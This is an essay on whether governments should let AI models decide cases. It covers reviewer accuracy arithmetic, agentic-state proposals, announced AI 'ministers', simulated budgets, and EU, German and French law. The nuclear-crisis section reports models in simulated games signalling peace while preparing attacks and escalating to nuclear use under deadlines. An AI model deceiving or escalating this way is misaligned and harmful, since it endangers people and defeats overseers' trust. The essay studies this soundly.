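Models have improved considerably since GPT-4, so there are now more tasks on which the AI is better than the person checking it. Vaccaro and her co-authors found that adding a person tended to make the results worse on tasks of this kind.

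Asking people to review everything may be part of the problem. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people check facts with the help of AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI settle the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people, and showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing.

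Fact-checking has right answers, though, and a model can be confident about Lund's "good reason" even when there is no right answer. A council that copied this arrangement would also be openly giving the model a decision-making role, which needs its own justification.

### When reviewing makes things worse

Review can reduce errors or add to them. Suppose that the council's model makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 500 are wrong. Caseworkers review them all and catch 40% of the wrong ones, so they correct 200 and miss 300. They also sometimes overturn correct recommendations, and if they do this more than 200 times a year, review adds more errors than it removes.

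| | No review | Caseworkers overturn 1% of correct recommendations | Caseworkers overturn 3% of correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors that get through | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| New errors by caseworkers | 0 | 95 | 285 |
| Total errors | 500 | 395 | 585 |
| Share of overturns that were right | – | 68% | 41% |

At 1%, review removes about a fifth of the errors. At 3%, the council would make fewer mistakes and save caseworkers' time without review. The break-even point is about 2.1% (200 ÷ 9,500), where new errors equal the 200 corrections.

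More generally, let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*f* < *c* × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

The limit becomes stricter as the model improves. Suppose a new version makes only 100 errors in 10,000 recommendations, and the caseworkers still catch 40% of errors and wrongly overturn 1% of correct recommendations. They now correct 40 errors and create 99, leaving 159. Their review, which used to improve the council's decisions, now adds 59 errors. The break-even rate for wrongly overturning correct recommendations has fallen to 0.4%.

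An auditor can apply this test without knowing all three rates. Review reduces errors when more than half of the overturns are right, as the last row of the table shows. She can take a random sample of overturned cases, have a senior caseworker decide them again without seeing either earlier answer, and count how many of the overturns the caseworker agrees with.

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but the council may consider some worse than others. Suppose the 200 corrections all restore benefit to people whom the model had wrongly refused, and the 285 new errors all pay people who weren't entitled. The council could reasonably accept the 285 wrong payments to restore benefit to 200 tenants who might otherwise be unable to pay their rent. But it should make that choice openly and weigh the cost against what else the money could buy.

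### Rules that require a human reviewer

Many laws and policies respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He argues that they assume people can provide this oversight, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption. More seriously, he argues that if people can't oversee a faulty tool, requiring them to do so makes the tool look acceptable without fixing it. The agency can say that an official makes the final decision, the supplier can say that its product only advises, and the official takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

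Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm.

One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which an agency can change. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, a good enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. The NEH case illustrates all of these except self-control. McDonald had good intentions towards at least some of the grants, but he couldn't change the outcome and didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons. Fox could have stopped any cancellation, but he was looking for grants to cancel.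 Both men were already part of the process, so requiring "a human in the loop" would not have changed anything.

Ascher thinks language models could help officials review literature, find weaknesses in a draft rule or set out competing views, but that agencies should use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. A task may not suit a model if checking the answer properly is impractical.

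Another reply is that even a reviewer who misses most errors has some value to the person affected. Lund can tell a caseworker that she needed a week at home before she could deal with forms, and he can act on that even though the software has no field for it. But this is a reason to have someone available to hear her, and that person doesn't need to approve 10,000 recommendations first.

Green's alternative has limits too. Congress had already set up a process for reviewing NEH grants, with expert panels, a council and a Senate-confirmed chair, and DOGE bypassed it. Prior approval can stop an agency from adopting a bad tool, but it can't stop two officials from ignoring the procedure and using a chatbot. Green is still right that an agency relying on human review as a safeguard should have evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

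### Signs that a review is empty

An office can collect most of this evidence from its own records. No single measure is enough, because each has an innocent explanation.

- **Minutes per case.** The software usually records when a caseworker opens a file and when she approves the recommendation. The council should look at the spread as well as the average, since an hour on one hard case can hide dozens of ten-second approvals. It can also do the sum before it buys the tool. Twelve minutes each for 10,000 files is 2,000 hours. If the budget allows for 500, the council has planned for three minutes a file, whatever its procedures say.
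- **The overturn rate.** Reviewers can't have caught more errors than the number of recommendations they overturned. If the model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases and caseworkers overturn 10 recommendations, they caught at most 2% of the errors. A low rate could also mean that the model is very good, so the council needs an independent estimate of how often it is wrong. A high rate proves little by itself, as the bail judges showed.
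- **What happens after an objection.** McDonald objected in writing and lost. An auditor can trace a few disagreements and see whose view prevailed, and whether caseworkers who disagree with the tool have to fill in extra forms or explain themselves to a manager.
- **Whether the official can explain the result.** McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", but he couldn't say why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. An auditor can ask a caseworker why she refused a claim last week, with the file in front of her but without the model's recommendation.
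- **How many planted errors reviewers catch.** This is the most direct test. The council takes old claims whose correct outcome it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and mixes them in with the day's work. Software stops these cases before any letter goes out. Airports test their staff in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage.

A planted-error test has to be fairly large to be useful. If reviewers catch 8 errors out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 61%. If they catch 40 out of 100, the range is about 31% to 50%. The planted errors should also resemble the model's real ones, because a recommendation that overlooks a hospital letter on page 31 is harder to catch than one with the wrong claimant's name on it.

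Planting too many errors would make reviewers look better than they are, because people find common things more easily than rare ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading files is a different task, but a caseworker who meets a real error once in a hundred cases will probably miss a larger share of errors than a test with errors in one case in five would suggest. The council can spread its 100 planted cases over several months to keep them rare.

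If caseworkers fail the test, the council can give them more time, fewer cases or a better display of the evidence, and then retest them. It could also ask them to record their own view before seeing the model's recommendation, which takes longer but gives the council two independent judgements to compare. If none of this helps, the council should accept that the model is deciding these claims and either justify that arrangement or end it.

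## When to let the system act: arguments and government trials

A council that wanted to let a model decide late claims could find most of its arguments in *The Agentic State*, a policy paper by Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) for a government technology centre in Berlin. The lead author, Luukas Ilves, was Estonia's chief information officer. The paper recommends that officials set measurable goals, leave agents to work out how to meet them, and step in only for exceptions. Its example goals include approving 90% of construction permits within ten days and processing routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy. Ilves and colleagues also ask whether human review sometimes becomes an "unnecessary overhead".

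The paper is, by its own description, relatively optimistic about how reliable the technology will be, and it largely leaves aside AI safety and ethics. Each of its arguments therefore needs to be tested separately, and some support much less autonomy than the paper proposes.

### Speed and volume

Requiring a person to approve every case limits how much time software can save. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. However much you speed up one part of a process, the total time can't fall below the time the other parts take. If a person accounts for half the total time, automating everything else can at most double the speed.

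The same law shows when the person isn't the main cause of delay. Suppose a late housing benefit claim like Maria Lund's takes 40 days. The council waits 28 days for payslips and letters, the complete file then waits 10 days for a caseworker, and the letter and payment take the last 2 days.

| What the council automates | Days per claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| The letter and payment | 38 |
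| The letter, payment and decision | 28 |
| The letter, payment and collection of documents | 10 |
| Everything | Close to 0 |

Letting an agent fetch payslips from the tax office saves far more time here than letting it decide cases, and the agent needs no power over the outcome to fetch them. In an office where complete files wait months for a decision, letting the agent decide would save more time. Anyone who proposes automating decisions to save time should first find out which steps take the longest.

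Volume is a better argument, because claimants will have agents too. Rystrøm and colleagues note that agents acting for individuals could substantially increase demand for public services, a problem named in the title of *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026). At 12 minutes each, 4,000 late claims take caseworkers 800 hours a year, and three times as many would take 2,400. Some of the new claims would come from people who had always been entitled to the money but had given up on the form, so the council shouldn't treat the increase simply as a nuisance. But if it hires nobody, the queue will grow or caseworkers will approve claims without reading them.

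Automated decisions would clear that queue, but a claimant's agent could submit the same claim in several wordings until one succeeded, then use that wording for everybody. A caseworker might notice the twentieth letter with the same paragraph about a hospital stay, but the council's system would detect the repetition only if someone had anticipated it.

In some emergencies, people can't respond in time. Software already blocks floods of malicious internet traffic before an engineer could read the alert. Ilves and colleagues would also let automated systems raise alert levels, send out repair teams and handle the first messages to the public. Sending a repair team to the wrong street wastes an hour, but a false public warning could cause a town to evacuate. Ilves and colleagues recognise the danger and ask how to stop automatic defences from escalating a crisis when a signal is ambiguous.

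### Equal treatment and repeated errors

Two people with the same claim should get the same answer, but often they don't. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

The book defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same, and bias as an average error in one direction. The two add up in a simple way:

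mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Reducing noise therefore improves accuracy even if the bias stays the same. Sunstein argues in the article *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that an algorithm can remove noise altogether, since it gives the same answer to the same input.

The formula can also hide something that matters to a council. Suppose 1,000 claimants were in hospital for seven weeks out of eight, like Lund, and a tribunal would allow each of them all eight. The model allows everyone seven weeks, while caseworkers allow eight weeks to 950 people and nothing to the other 50, depending only on who opened the file.

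| | Caseworkers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.16 | 1 |
| Noise² | 3.04 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 3.20 | 1 |
| People underpaid | 50 | 1,000 |
| Total weeks underpaid | 400 | 1,000 |

By the usual measure, the model is three times as accurate, but it underpays twenty times as many people and withholds two and a half times as much money. Someone who considers losing eight weeks' rent a disaster and losing one week's an annoyance could still reasonably prefer the model.

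The council can also correct the model's error more easily, because it can do so everywhere at once. A single successful appeal could reveal the problem, and the council could then change the instruction and pay all 1,000 people. Somebody would have to reread the files to find the caseworkers' 50 mistakes. But the council can only correct the model's error if someone recognises it. Few people will appeal over one week, and anyone who compares their letter with a neighbour's will find that the council treated them the same.

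Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows how far such an error can spread. From 2015, the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by dividing their annual income evenly across the year, and demanded money back when the result didn't match what they had reported. The estimates were wrong for anyone with irregular hours, and the rule had no legal basis, though it was applied consistently. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. The scheme used no language model and had almost no noise, which makes it a fairly clean test of the argument from consistency.

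A language model's decisions can change with the wording of the input or by chance. Software that applies a fixed formula doesn't vary in this way, so a council that values equal treatment should use ordinary code for any rule it can write down, and use the language model to extract the numbers the code needs from documents.

Ilves and colleagues expect agents to apply inclusive rules more consistently than people do, but they also describe the future state as "customised and personalised, not consistent and formulaic". When a system creates a different service for each citizen, it is harder to tell whether two citizens received equal treatment.

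Equal treatment also requires noticing when cases differ in ways the rules didn't foresee. The paper responds that agents can understand what a policy is for, apply judgement to a wide range of cases, and pass the most complex or novel ones to human experts. A current model could well recognise that a claimant whose landlord has died is in an unusual position. Cases that look ordinary are harder. If Lund's file contained only a discharge date, the model would have no reason to think her claim was novel, and a caseworker would learn about her week of recovery only by phoning her.

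### Cost and the loss of staff

Ilves and colleagues say that labour is the main expense in designing public services. Even Estonia has spent millions of euros rebuilding its services around events such as the birth of a child. They expect agents to put together services for each person at close to zero marginal cost.

That figure leaves out the cost of putting mistakes right. Suppose that automating a late claim saves 12 minutes of a caseworker's time, and that correcting a wrong decision takes 5 hours of letters, review and perhaps a tribunal hearing. The council still saves time as long as:

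extra error rate < time saved per case ÷ time to correct one error

Here that is 12 ÷ 300, or 4%. If the model's error rate is 4 percentage points higher than the caseworkers', the council spends 800 hours correcting 160 extra errors, which cancels the time saved. A model that made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers would also reduce the time spent on corrections. The paper's target of 97% accuracy is therefore little guide to savings until somebody has measured the caseworkers' accuracy on the same claims.

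The calculation also assumes that people discover the errors. An error that nobody appeals costs the council nothing, and the claimant bears the whole loss. A budget report could show a large saving because errors went unappealed.

Letting the system act can also leave a government unable to manage without it. Branwen, who favours agents, concedes that people who oversee a good automatic system lose their skills and can end up making more errors than they correct. He presents this as a reason to remove the person from the process. For a government, it is also a reason to worry, because the caseworkers who knew how to judge a late claim may have left by the time the supplier goes out of business, a court stops the system, or an update makes it worse.

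A council can guard against this by sending a random 5% of its claims, about 200 cases a year, to people who decide them without the model. This takes only about 40 hours of staff time a year, keeps someone in practice, and lets the council continuously compare the model's decisions with a person's. The full workload is 800 hours, so the council couldn't replace the system overnight, but it would have someone who could train the others.

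### Do systems that act give better answers?

Branwen argues, more ambitiously, that agents will also be more intelligent than advisers, because they can choose their own data and calculations. In his short proof, an agent could always choose only to answer, and would then do as well as an adviser. It would do better when acting helps, so the best agent can never be worse than the best adviser.

The proof rests on two conditions that Branwen states in passing. The agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it must operate for long enough to make up for the losses its experiments cause. Experiments in a video game do no harm. But a benefits agent would learn what happens after a refusal by refusing people, and a council has no right to do that to get better data. A developer could instead train the agent on past cases or a simulation, but its performance would then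 depend on how closely they resemble real claims.

The argument also conflates gathering information with exercising the council's power. An agent is gathering information when it searches Lund's file, finds a gap in her payslips and checks the tax record, but it is exercising the council's power if it refuses her claim. Nearly all of the gain in intelligence that Branwen describes comes from gathering information, which the council can permit while a caseworker still decides the claim. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that governments could delegate processes to agents and concentrate on oversight and decision-making themselves.

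His economic argument is that people will choose agents because they want things done, and that anyone who insists on advice alone will lose to competitors. This seems right for share trading, where a slow firm loses money to a fast one. But Lund's council has no rival that will take over her housing benefit by deciding faster. Competition between states is more like the market he describes, which is why he expects military pressure to wear away human control. His prediction about what governments will do doesn't show that they would be right to do it.

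### The argument from candour

A council whose caseworkers approve recommendations in 40 seconds could admit that the model decides. It could then test the system as a decision-maker before using it, record every decision, and let claimants appeal against its decisions as automated ones. None of these safeguards may apply to an influential model that officially only advises, because on paper an official made the decision.

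The NEH grants case supports this argument, because the government's official record did not mention ChatGPT. If the government had published a rule that a chatbot's "yes" would end a grant, scholars could have tested the question on a few famous projects and exposed the results within a day.

Advice can also shape a decision without anyone intending it. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget between four areas of government before and after talking to a chatbot. Those who talked to a politically slanted chatbot moved their budgets towards its slant, whatever their own party, and were mostly unaware of it. An official influenced in this way would sign the budget in good faith, believing it was her own work.

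But this is mainly an argument for disclosure. The council could store each recommendation with the file, tell Lund that a model had made one, and test the recommendations as strictly as it would test decisions. That would bring most of the benefits of candour and keep a person who could listen to her. Candour does rule out letting the model decide while an official signs as if the decision were their own, but it doesn't settle whether the council should repair the review or drop it.

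A government can announce that a machine makes its decisions without letting anybody see how. Ilves and colleagues argue that fully logged decisions would leave less room for corruption. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the research group AlgorithmWatch warns of the opposite. If a system that nobody can audit chooses the winners of public contracts, a corrupt government could alter its code or training data to favour certain bidders and leave no trace. Bribing a committee is riskier because its members can talk. A log helps only if independent people can read it and run the same bids through the same system again.

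### What governments have actually handed over

Kayser-Bril was writing about Diella, which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented in September 2025 as the world's first AI minister. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's website for public services.

In law, the AI minister Diella was a project for which Rama was responsible. A decree of September 2025 put him in charge of "the establishment and functioning" of a virtual ministry of that name. Asked whether this violated the constitution, President Bajram Begaj stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, Courthouse News reported. A commentary published by European Western Balkans (2025) noted that Albanian law has no provision for an AI minister, but Diella's speech, played on screens in parliament,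 included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", according to the broadcaster DW.

There is no public evidence that Diella has decided anything. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February that Diella technically remained a chatbot. The court case concerned the actor Anila Bisha, who said that she had licensed her face and voice for the website's assistant and had never agreed to become a minister. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reported that by August the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Prosecutors had meanwhile charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The tenders under investigation did not include Diella's development.

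The government's plans have since become more modest. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Albania's Media and Information Agency reports a speech in which Rama said that work on a new electronic procurement system was ready to begin. Diella would collect companies' details from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer had to gather certificates, and would help with technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, technology will support every step, but decision-making "will remain human". In another notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister sets a target of autumn the following year for introducing AI into procurement.

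This is probably a sensible plan, but it gives up Rama's original argument, that nobody could bribe a machine. If people still choose the winner, bidders can still try to bribe them. Rama's speech also contains some evidence that Albania didn't need an AI minister to make progress. He said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% the year before he spoke. If the figures are right, nearly all of that improvement came before Diella had any part in procurement.

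Other governments have also announced roles that sound alike and carry very different powers.

| System | Title or description | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Minister for artificial intelligence | None shown so far; officials are to keep the decision |
| National AI System, United Arab Emirates | Advisory member of the cabinet | Advice to ministers |
| SKAI, Kazakhstan | Member of a sovereign fund's board | One vote |
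| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Assistant for public services | Completes some services in the chat |
| Public-service agent, South Korea | Assistant inside commercial apps | Planned for certificates and bookings |

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced in June 2025 that the country's National AI System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. The role is formally advisory, but its influence depends on how often ministers reject the system's advice, and cabinets don't usually publish that information.

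In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board, which is formally more power than Diella has ever had. But a single vote changes the result only when the other directors are almost evenly divided. SKAI could have much more influence through the analysis it gives the directors before they vote, which it could provide just as well without a seat.

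Of the systems already in use, Diia.AI does the most, although its description is the most modest. In *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation says that people can get advice and complete some services within the chat, and calls the result an "agent-based state". The first full service available at its launch in September 2025 was a certificate of income. The state already holds that information, the applicant is entitled to it, and either can tell if the certificate is wrong. South Korea's interior ministry chose similar tasks in October 2025, when it agreed with Naver and Kakao to offer certificates and bookings for public facilities through AI agents in their apps.

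The systems with the grandest titles mostly advise, while those that act handle tasks requiring hardly any discretion. None of these trials can yet show how well a language model would exercise real discretion on behalf of a state.

### Models in charge of simulated governments

Simulations come closer to that question, because researchers can give a model full control without harming anyone.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán asked four models in April 2026 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas of spending. They told each model that it was a public policy expert and described the country's main problems. Each model produced six budgets for Spain and six for Germany, 48 in all. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, all well behind the best models available by the end of the year.

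European countries spend about 40% to 45% of their social budgets on pensions and older people. The models allocated an average of 15.3% to this category in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. Claude came closest to actual spending, with 25.6% and 19.7%, while GPT-4o allocated only about 8% in each country. The models also allocated around four times the actual share to housing and twice the actual share to employment. Spain's budget in the exercise was $390 billion, so a government that carried out the average plan would cut spending on older people by roughly $100 billion a year.

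Part of that gap comes from how the researchers set up the task. Their 12 areas included education, justice and the environment, which take up little or none of the reference budget, so the other shares had to shrink. The prompt also mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment. The models had to fill in 72 budget lines, only 5 of which concerned pensions. An equal split between the lines would have given pensions 6.9%, which is close to GPT-4o's figure, so its allocation may mainly reflect the layout of the form and not any view about pensioners.

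That explanation is hardly reassuring for a finance ministry, because the number of lines on a form shouldn't affect anyone's pension. Real pension spending reflects promises to people who have already retired. A minister who proposed cutting it by two thirds would soon face their opposition, but the exercise included none.

A model did better when the researchers specified the goal. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters set tax rates for a simulated population, also played by a language model. Its rates came close to those economic theory recommends for balancing equality against the incentive to work. In the simulation, some majorities exploited minorities, and some changes of leader left people better off. But the simulation relies on strong assumptions, including a small population, and its citizens have whatever habits the language model gives them,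 so it is more convincing for comparing tax ideas than for predicting revenue.

*SimCity* (2025) extends the approach to a simulated city in which language models play households, firms, a government and a central bank. The government taxes and spends, and the bank sets interest rates. The models only propose actions, and ordinary software checks each one before carrying it out.

The difference between the budget exercise and the tax simulation matters for the proposal that officials set goals and agents pursue them. A model can be good at finding the policy that maximises what officials have specified, but if they leave the goal open, its output also determines the priorities. Most political argument is about what to maximise and how much weight to give pensioners against young tenants, so officials who had fully specified the goal would already have done much of the governing.

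The most alarming results come from simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

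No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but happened, and threats led to retaliation more often than to compliance. Some models signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack.

Deadlines changed the results. Claude won every game against the other models when there was no time limit, but only a third of the games with one. GPT-5.2 won no games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. It seemed passive in the open-ended games, but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose because time was running out. A ministry that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

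These numbers are small, since each model played only 12 games against its rivals. Every game also produced a winner, so the models had less reason to settle for a draw than a real leader would. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people behave. He cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those were older models, but Payne's results don't suggest that the problem has gone away.

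### Five tasks compared

Some advice on choosing tasks for agents is too general to settle individual cases. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), for example, recommends balancing high potential with manageable complexity. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) is more specific, and lists clear documentation, consistent structure and repetition as features that make public tasks suitable for automation. But awarding a contract involves a lot of documentation in a consistent format, and that doesn't make it safe to automate.

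Discretion, reversibility, volume and ease of checking also matter. Reversibility is whether the state can correct a mistake, and ease of checking is how quickly someone else could tell that a decision was wrong.

| Task | Discretion | Reversibility | Volume | Ease of checking | Suitable role for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a permit | Low | High | High | Easy | Renews; people decide refusals |
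| Assessing a benefit | Low for the amount, high for "good reason" | Mixed | High | Easy for the amount, hard for the reason | Collects evidence; people judge reasons |
| Awarding a contract | Medium to high | Low once work starts | Low | Easy for price, hard for quality | Checks bids; people choose |
| Drafting a regulation | High | Medium | Low | Hard, and effects take years | Drafts and tests options |
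| Ordering a military strike | High | None | Varies | Hard in the time available | Supplies information |

Volume is the only one of the four that gives a reason to automate. The other three determine whether that reason is good enough, and high volume makes a bad answer on any of them worse because the system will repeat the problem across more cases. The last column shows which roles would be sensible, but the law may forbid some of them, and a system that acts needs further safeguards even where the law allows it.

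A system could renew a market trader's permit if the trader has paid the fee, has the same stall as last year and has received no complaints. Software can check all of this, and the council can withdraw a permit renewed by mistake. If the system grants renewals and people decide refusals, the system's mistakes will mostly help applicants. Dishonest applicants will learn what it accepts, so the council should also inspect a random sample of approvals. Mistakes are harder to reverse for the construction permits in *The Agentic State*, since few councils would order an owner to demolish a finished building because an agent had misread the zoning plan.

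**Assessing a benefit.** Ordinary code can calculate Lund's monthly amount from figures that a model has read from her payslips, and she can check those figures against her own copies. A person should judge whether she had a good reason for applying late. She could lose her flat while she waits, and paying her later wouldn't get it back, so the system should at least be able to pay the undisputed part of her claim at once.

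The argument from volume mostly doesn't apply to awarding contracts, because a committee's time costs little compared with a hospital or a motorway. Bidders also have a strong incentive to discover what wording scores well with a model. A model is more useful for finding missing documents, suspiciously similar bids and specifications that only one company could meet. Albania's current plan for Diella is close to this.

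**Drafting a regulation.** Ilves and colleagues imagine legislators setting broad goals while agents adjust specific rules and thresholds with little or no human intervention. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws more cautious lessons from administrative law. It argues that an AI system making such decisions should give reasons, follow established procedures and take account of public participation, and that people might reserve some matters for themselves because of their significance for human life. Agents could still work in a more limited role. For example, a legislature might let software vary a city's congestion charge between 5 and 9 euros according to traffic. This would be more like renewing a permit, because legislators would already have settled the difficult question and the system could undo a bad adjustment the next morning.

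**Ordering a military strike.** The argument from speed is strongest in war, where waiting for a person can mean losing a ship. Navies already have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because the crew may have only seconds and the target is a fast object heading towards them. Choosing a target in a town requires judgements about who is there and how much harm to civilians would be justified, and a commander often has hours to make them. Payne's results are another reason to leave that decision to a person, since a deadline alone turned an apparently cautious model into one that would use nuclear weapons.

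## Whether the law allows the decision to be delegated

A council can have good reasons to let a model decide but no legal power to do so. Countries distinguish advice from decisions differently, so the same arrangement can count as an automated decision under one law, a person's decision under another, and possibly no decision at all under a third.

Suppose Maria Lund's council has its model score every late claim from 0 to 100 for the strength of the claimant's reason. Software marks claims scoring 50 or more "allow" and the rest "refuse". Every Friday an official opens a list of about 80 claim numbers and scores and clicks "approve all". He can open any file and change any result, but last year he changed only 12 of 4,000. Lund's claim scored 41, and the council sent her a letter refusing her claim for all eight weeks.

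### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, but the council would argue that the refusal was not based solely on automated processing because its official approved it.

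The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score to her but treated the weighting of the factors behind it as a trade secret. It added that it only passed on information and that its customers made the decisions.

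The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the score played "a determining role" in whether the customer got credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank had made a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

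A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on that finding about how banks behaved. If a lender often departed from the score, the same score could count as mere advice. Lund's council would therefore have to produce figures on how often it changed the system's output, and 12 changes in 4,000 would weaken any claim that the system only advises.

The council could argue that SCHUFA involved a separate company, whereas the council runs the model itself and can explain the scores. That weakens the argument about a gap, but it doesn't show that the official decided anything. European data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 that oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the result. The Friday official has the authority, but he doesn't look at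 the evidence.

If the decision is automated, Article 22 forbids it unless an exception applies. The CJEU described this as a prohibition in principle, so it protects Lund even if she doesn't object. The exceptions are a contract that makes the decision necessary, the person's explicit consent, and a law that authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. A benefits office can realistically use only the last, since a tenant who needs the money to pay her rent is hardly free to refuse consent.

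Lund's case is also harder to automate legally because the hospital letter that might help her win contains health data. Health data belongs to a special category, and an automated decision can rely on it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### What changed in Europe in 2026

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise text among member states dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from June, lists no amendment to Article 22 among the GDPR amendments then under discussion.

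Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October. White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. The original Article 22 therefore still applied in late 2026.

The EU amended its AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. Digital Policy Alert dates the Council's adoption to 29 June 2026 and the amendment's entry into force to 27 July. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk under the Act. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system.

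The National Law Review reported in July that the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as benefits, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers how people design and supervise a system. It doesn't require someone to judge each claim, and it doesn't settle whether Lund's council may delegate the decision. A council could buy a system that staff can easily override and still break Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody had authorised automated decisions.

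### Discretion in Germany and self-learning systems in France

EU countries can add their own limits. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and there is, in translation, "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment". An authority has a margin of assessment when courts largely accept its evaluation, as they do with examination marks.

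Lund's council has discretion under this test because the law provides that it "may" pay for late weeks if she had a good reason. If the law required the council to pay whenever there was a good reason, German lawyers would probably see no discretion, because courts usually decide for themselves whether a phrase as open as "good reason" applies. Section 35a might then permit a statute to automate the judgement that is hardest for a language model, whether a reason is good enough. Checking whether the law gives discretion is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the model can do the task.

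German benefits offices mostly follow a separate rule, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which also covers housing benefit. The rule allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The office must also take account of relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. The section doesn't mention discretion, but Lund's need for a week at home after hospital seems a clear reason to involve an official.

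France's Constitutional Council has limited which algorithms can make government decisions alone. In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, it upheld a law allowing public bodies to make some individual decisions solely by algorithm, partly because those bodies would define the rules and criteria in advance. It also held that a public body must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm was applied to them. A public body therefore can't rely exclusively on algorithms that can revise their own rules without its control and validation.

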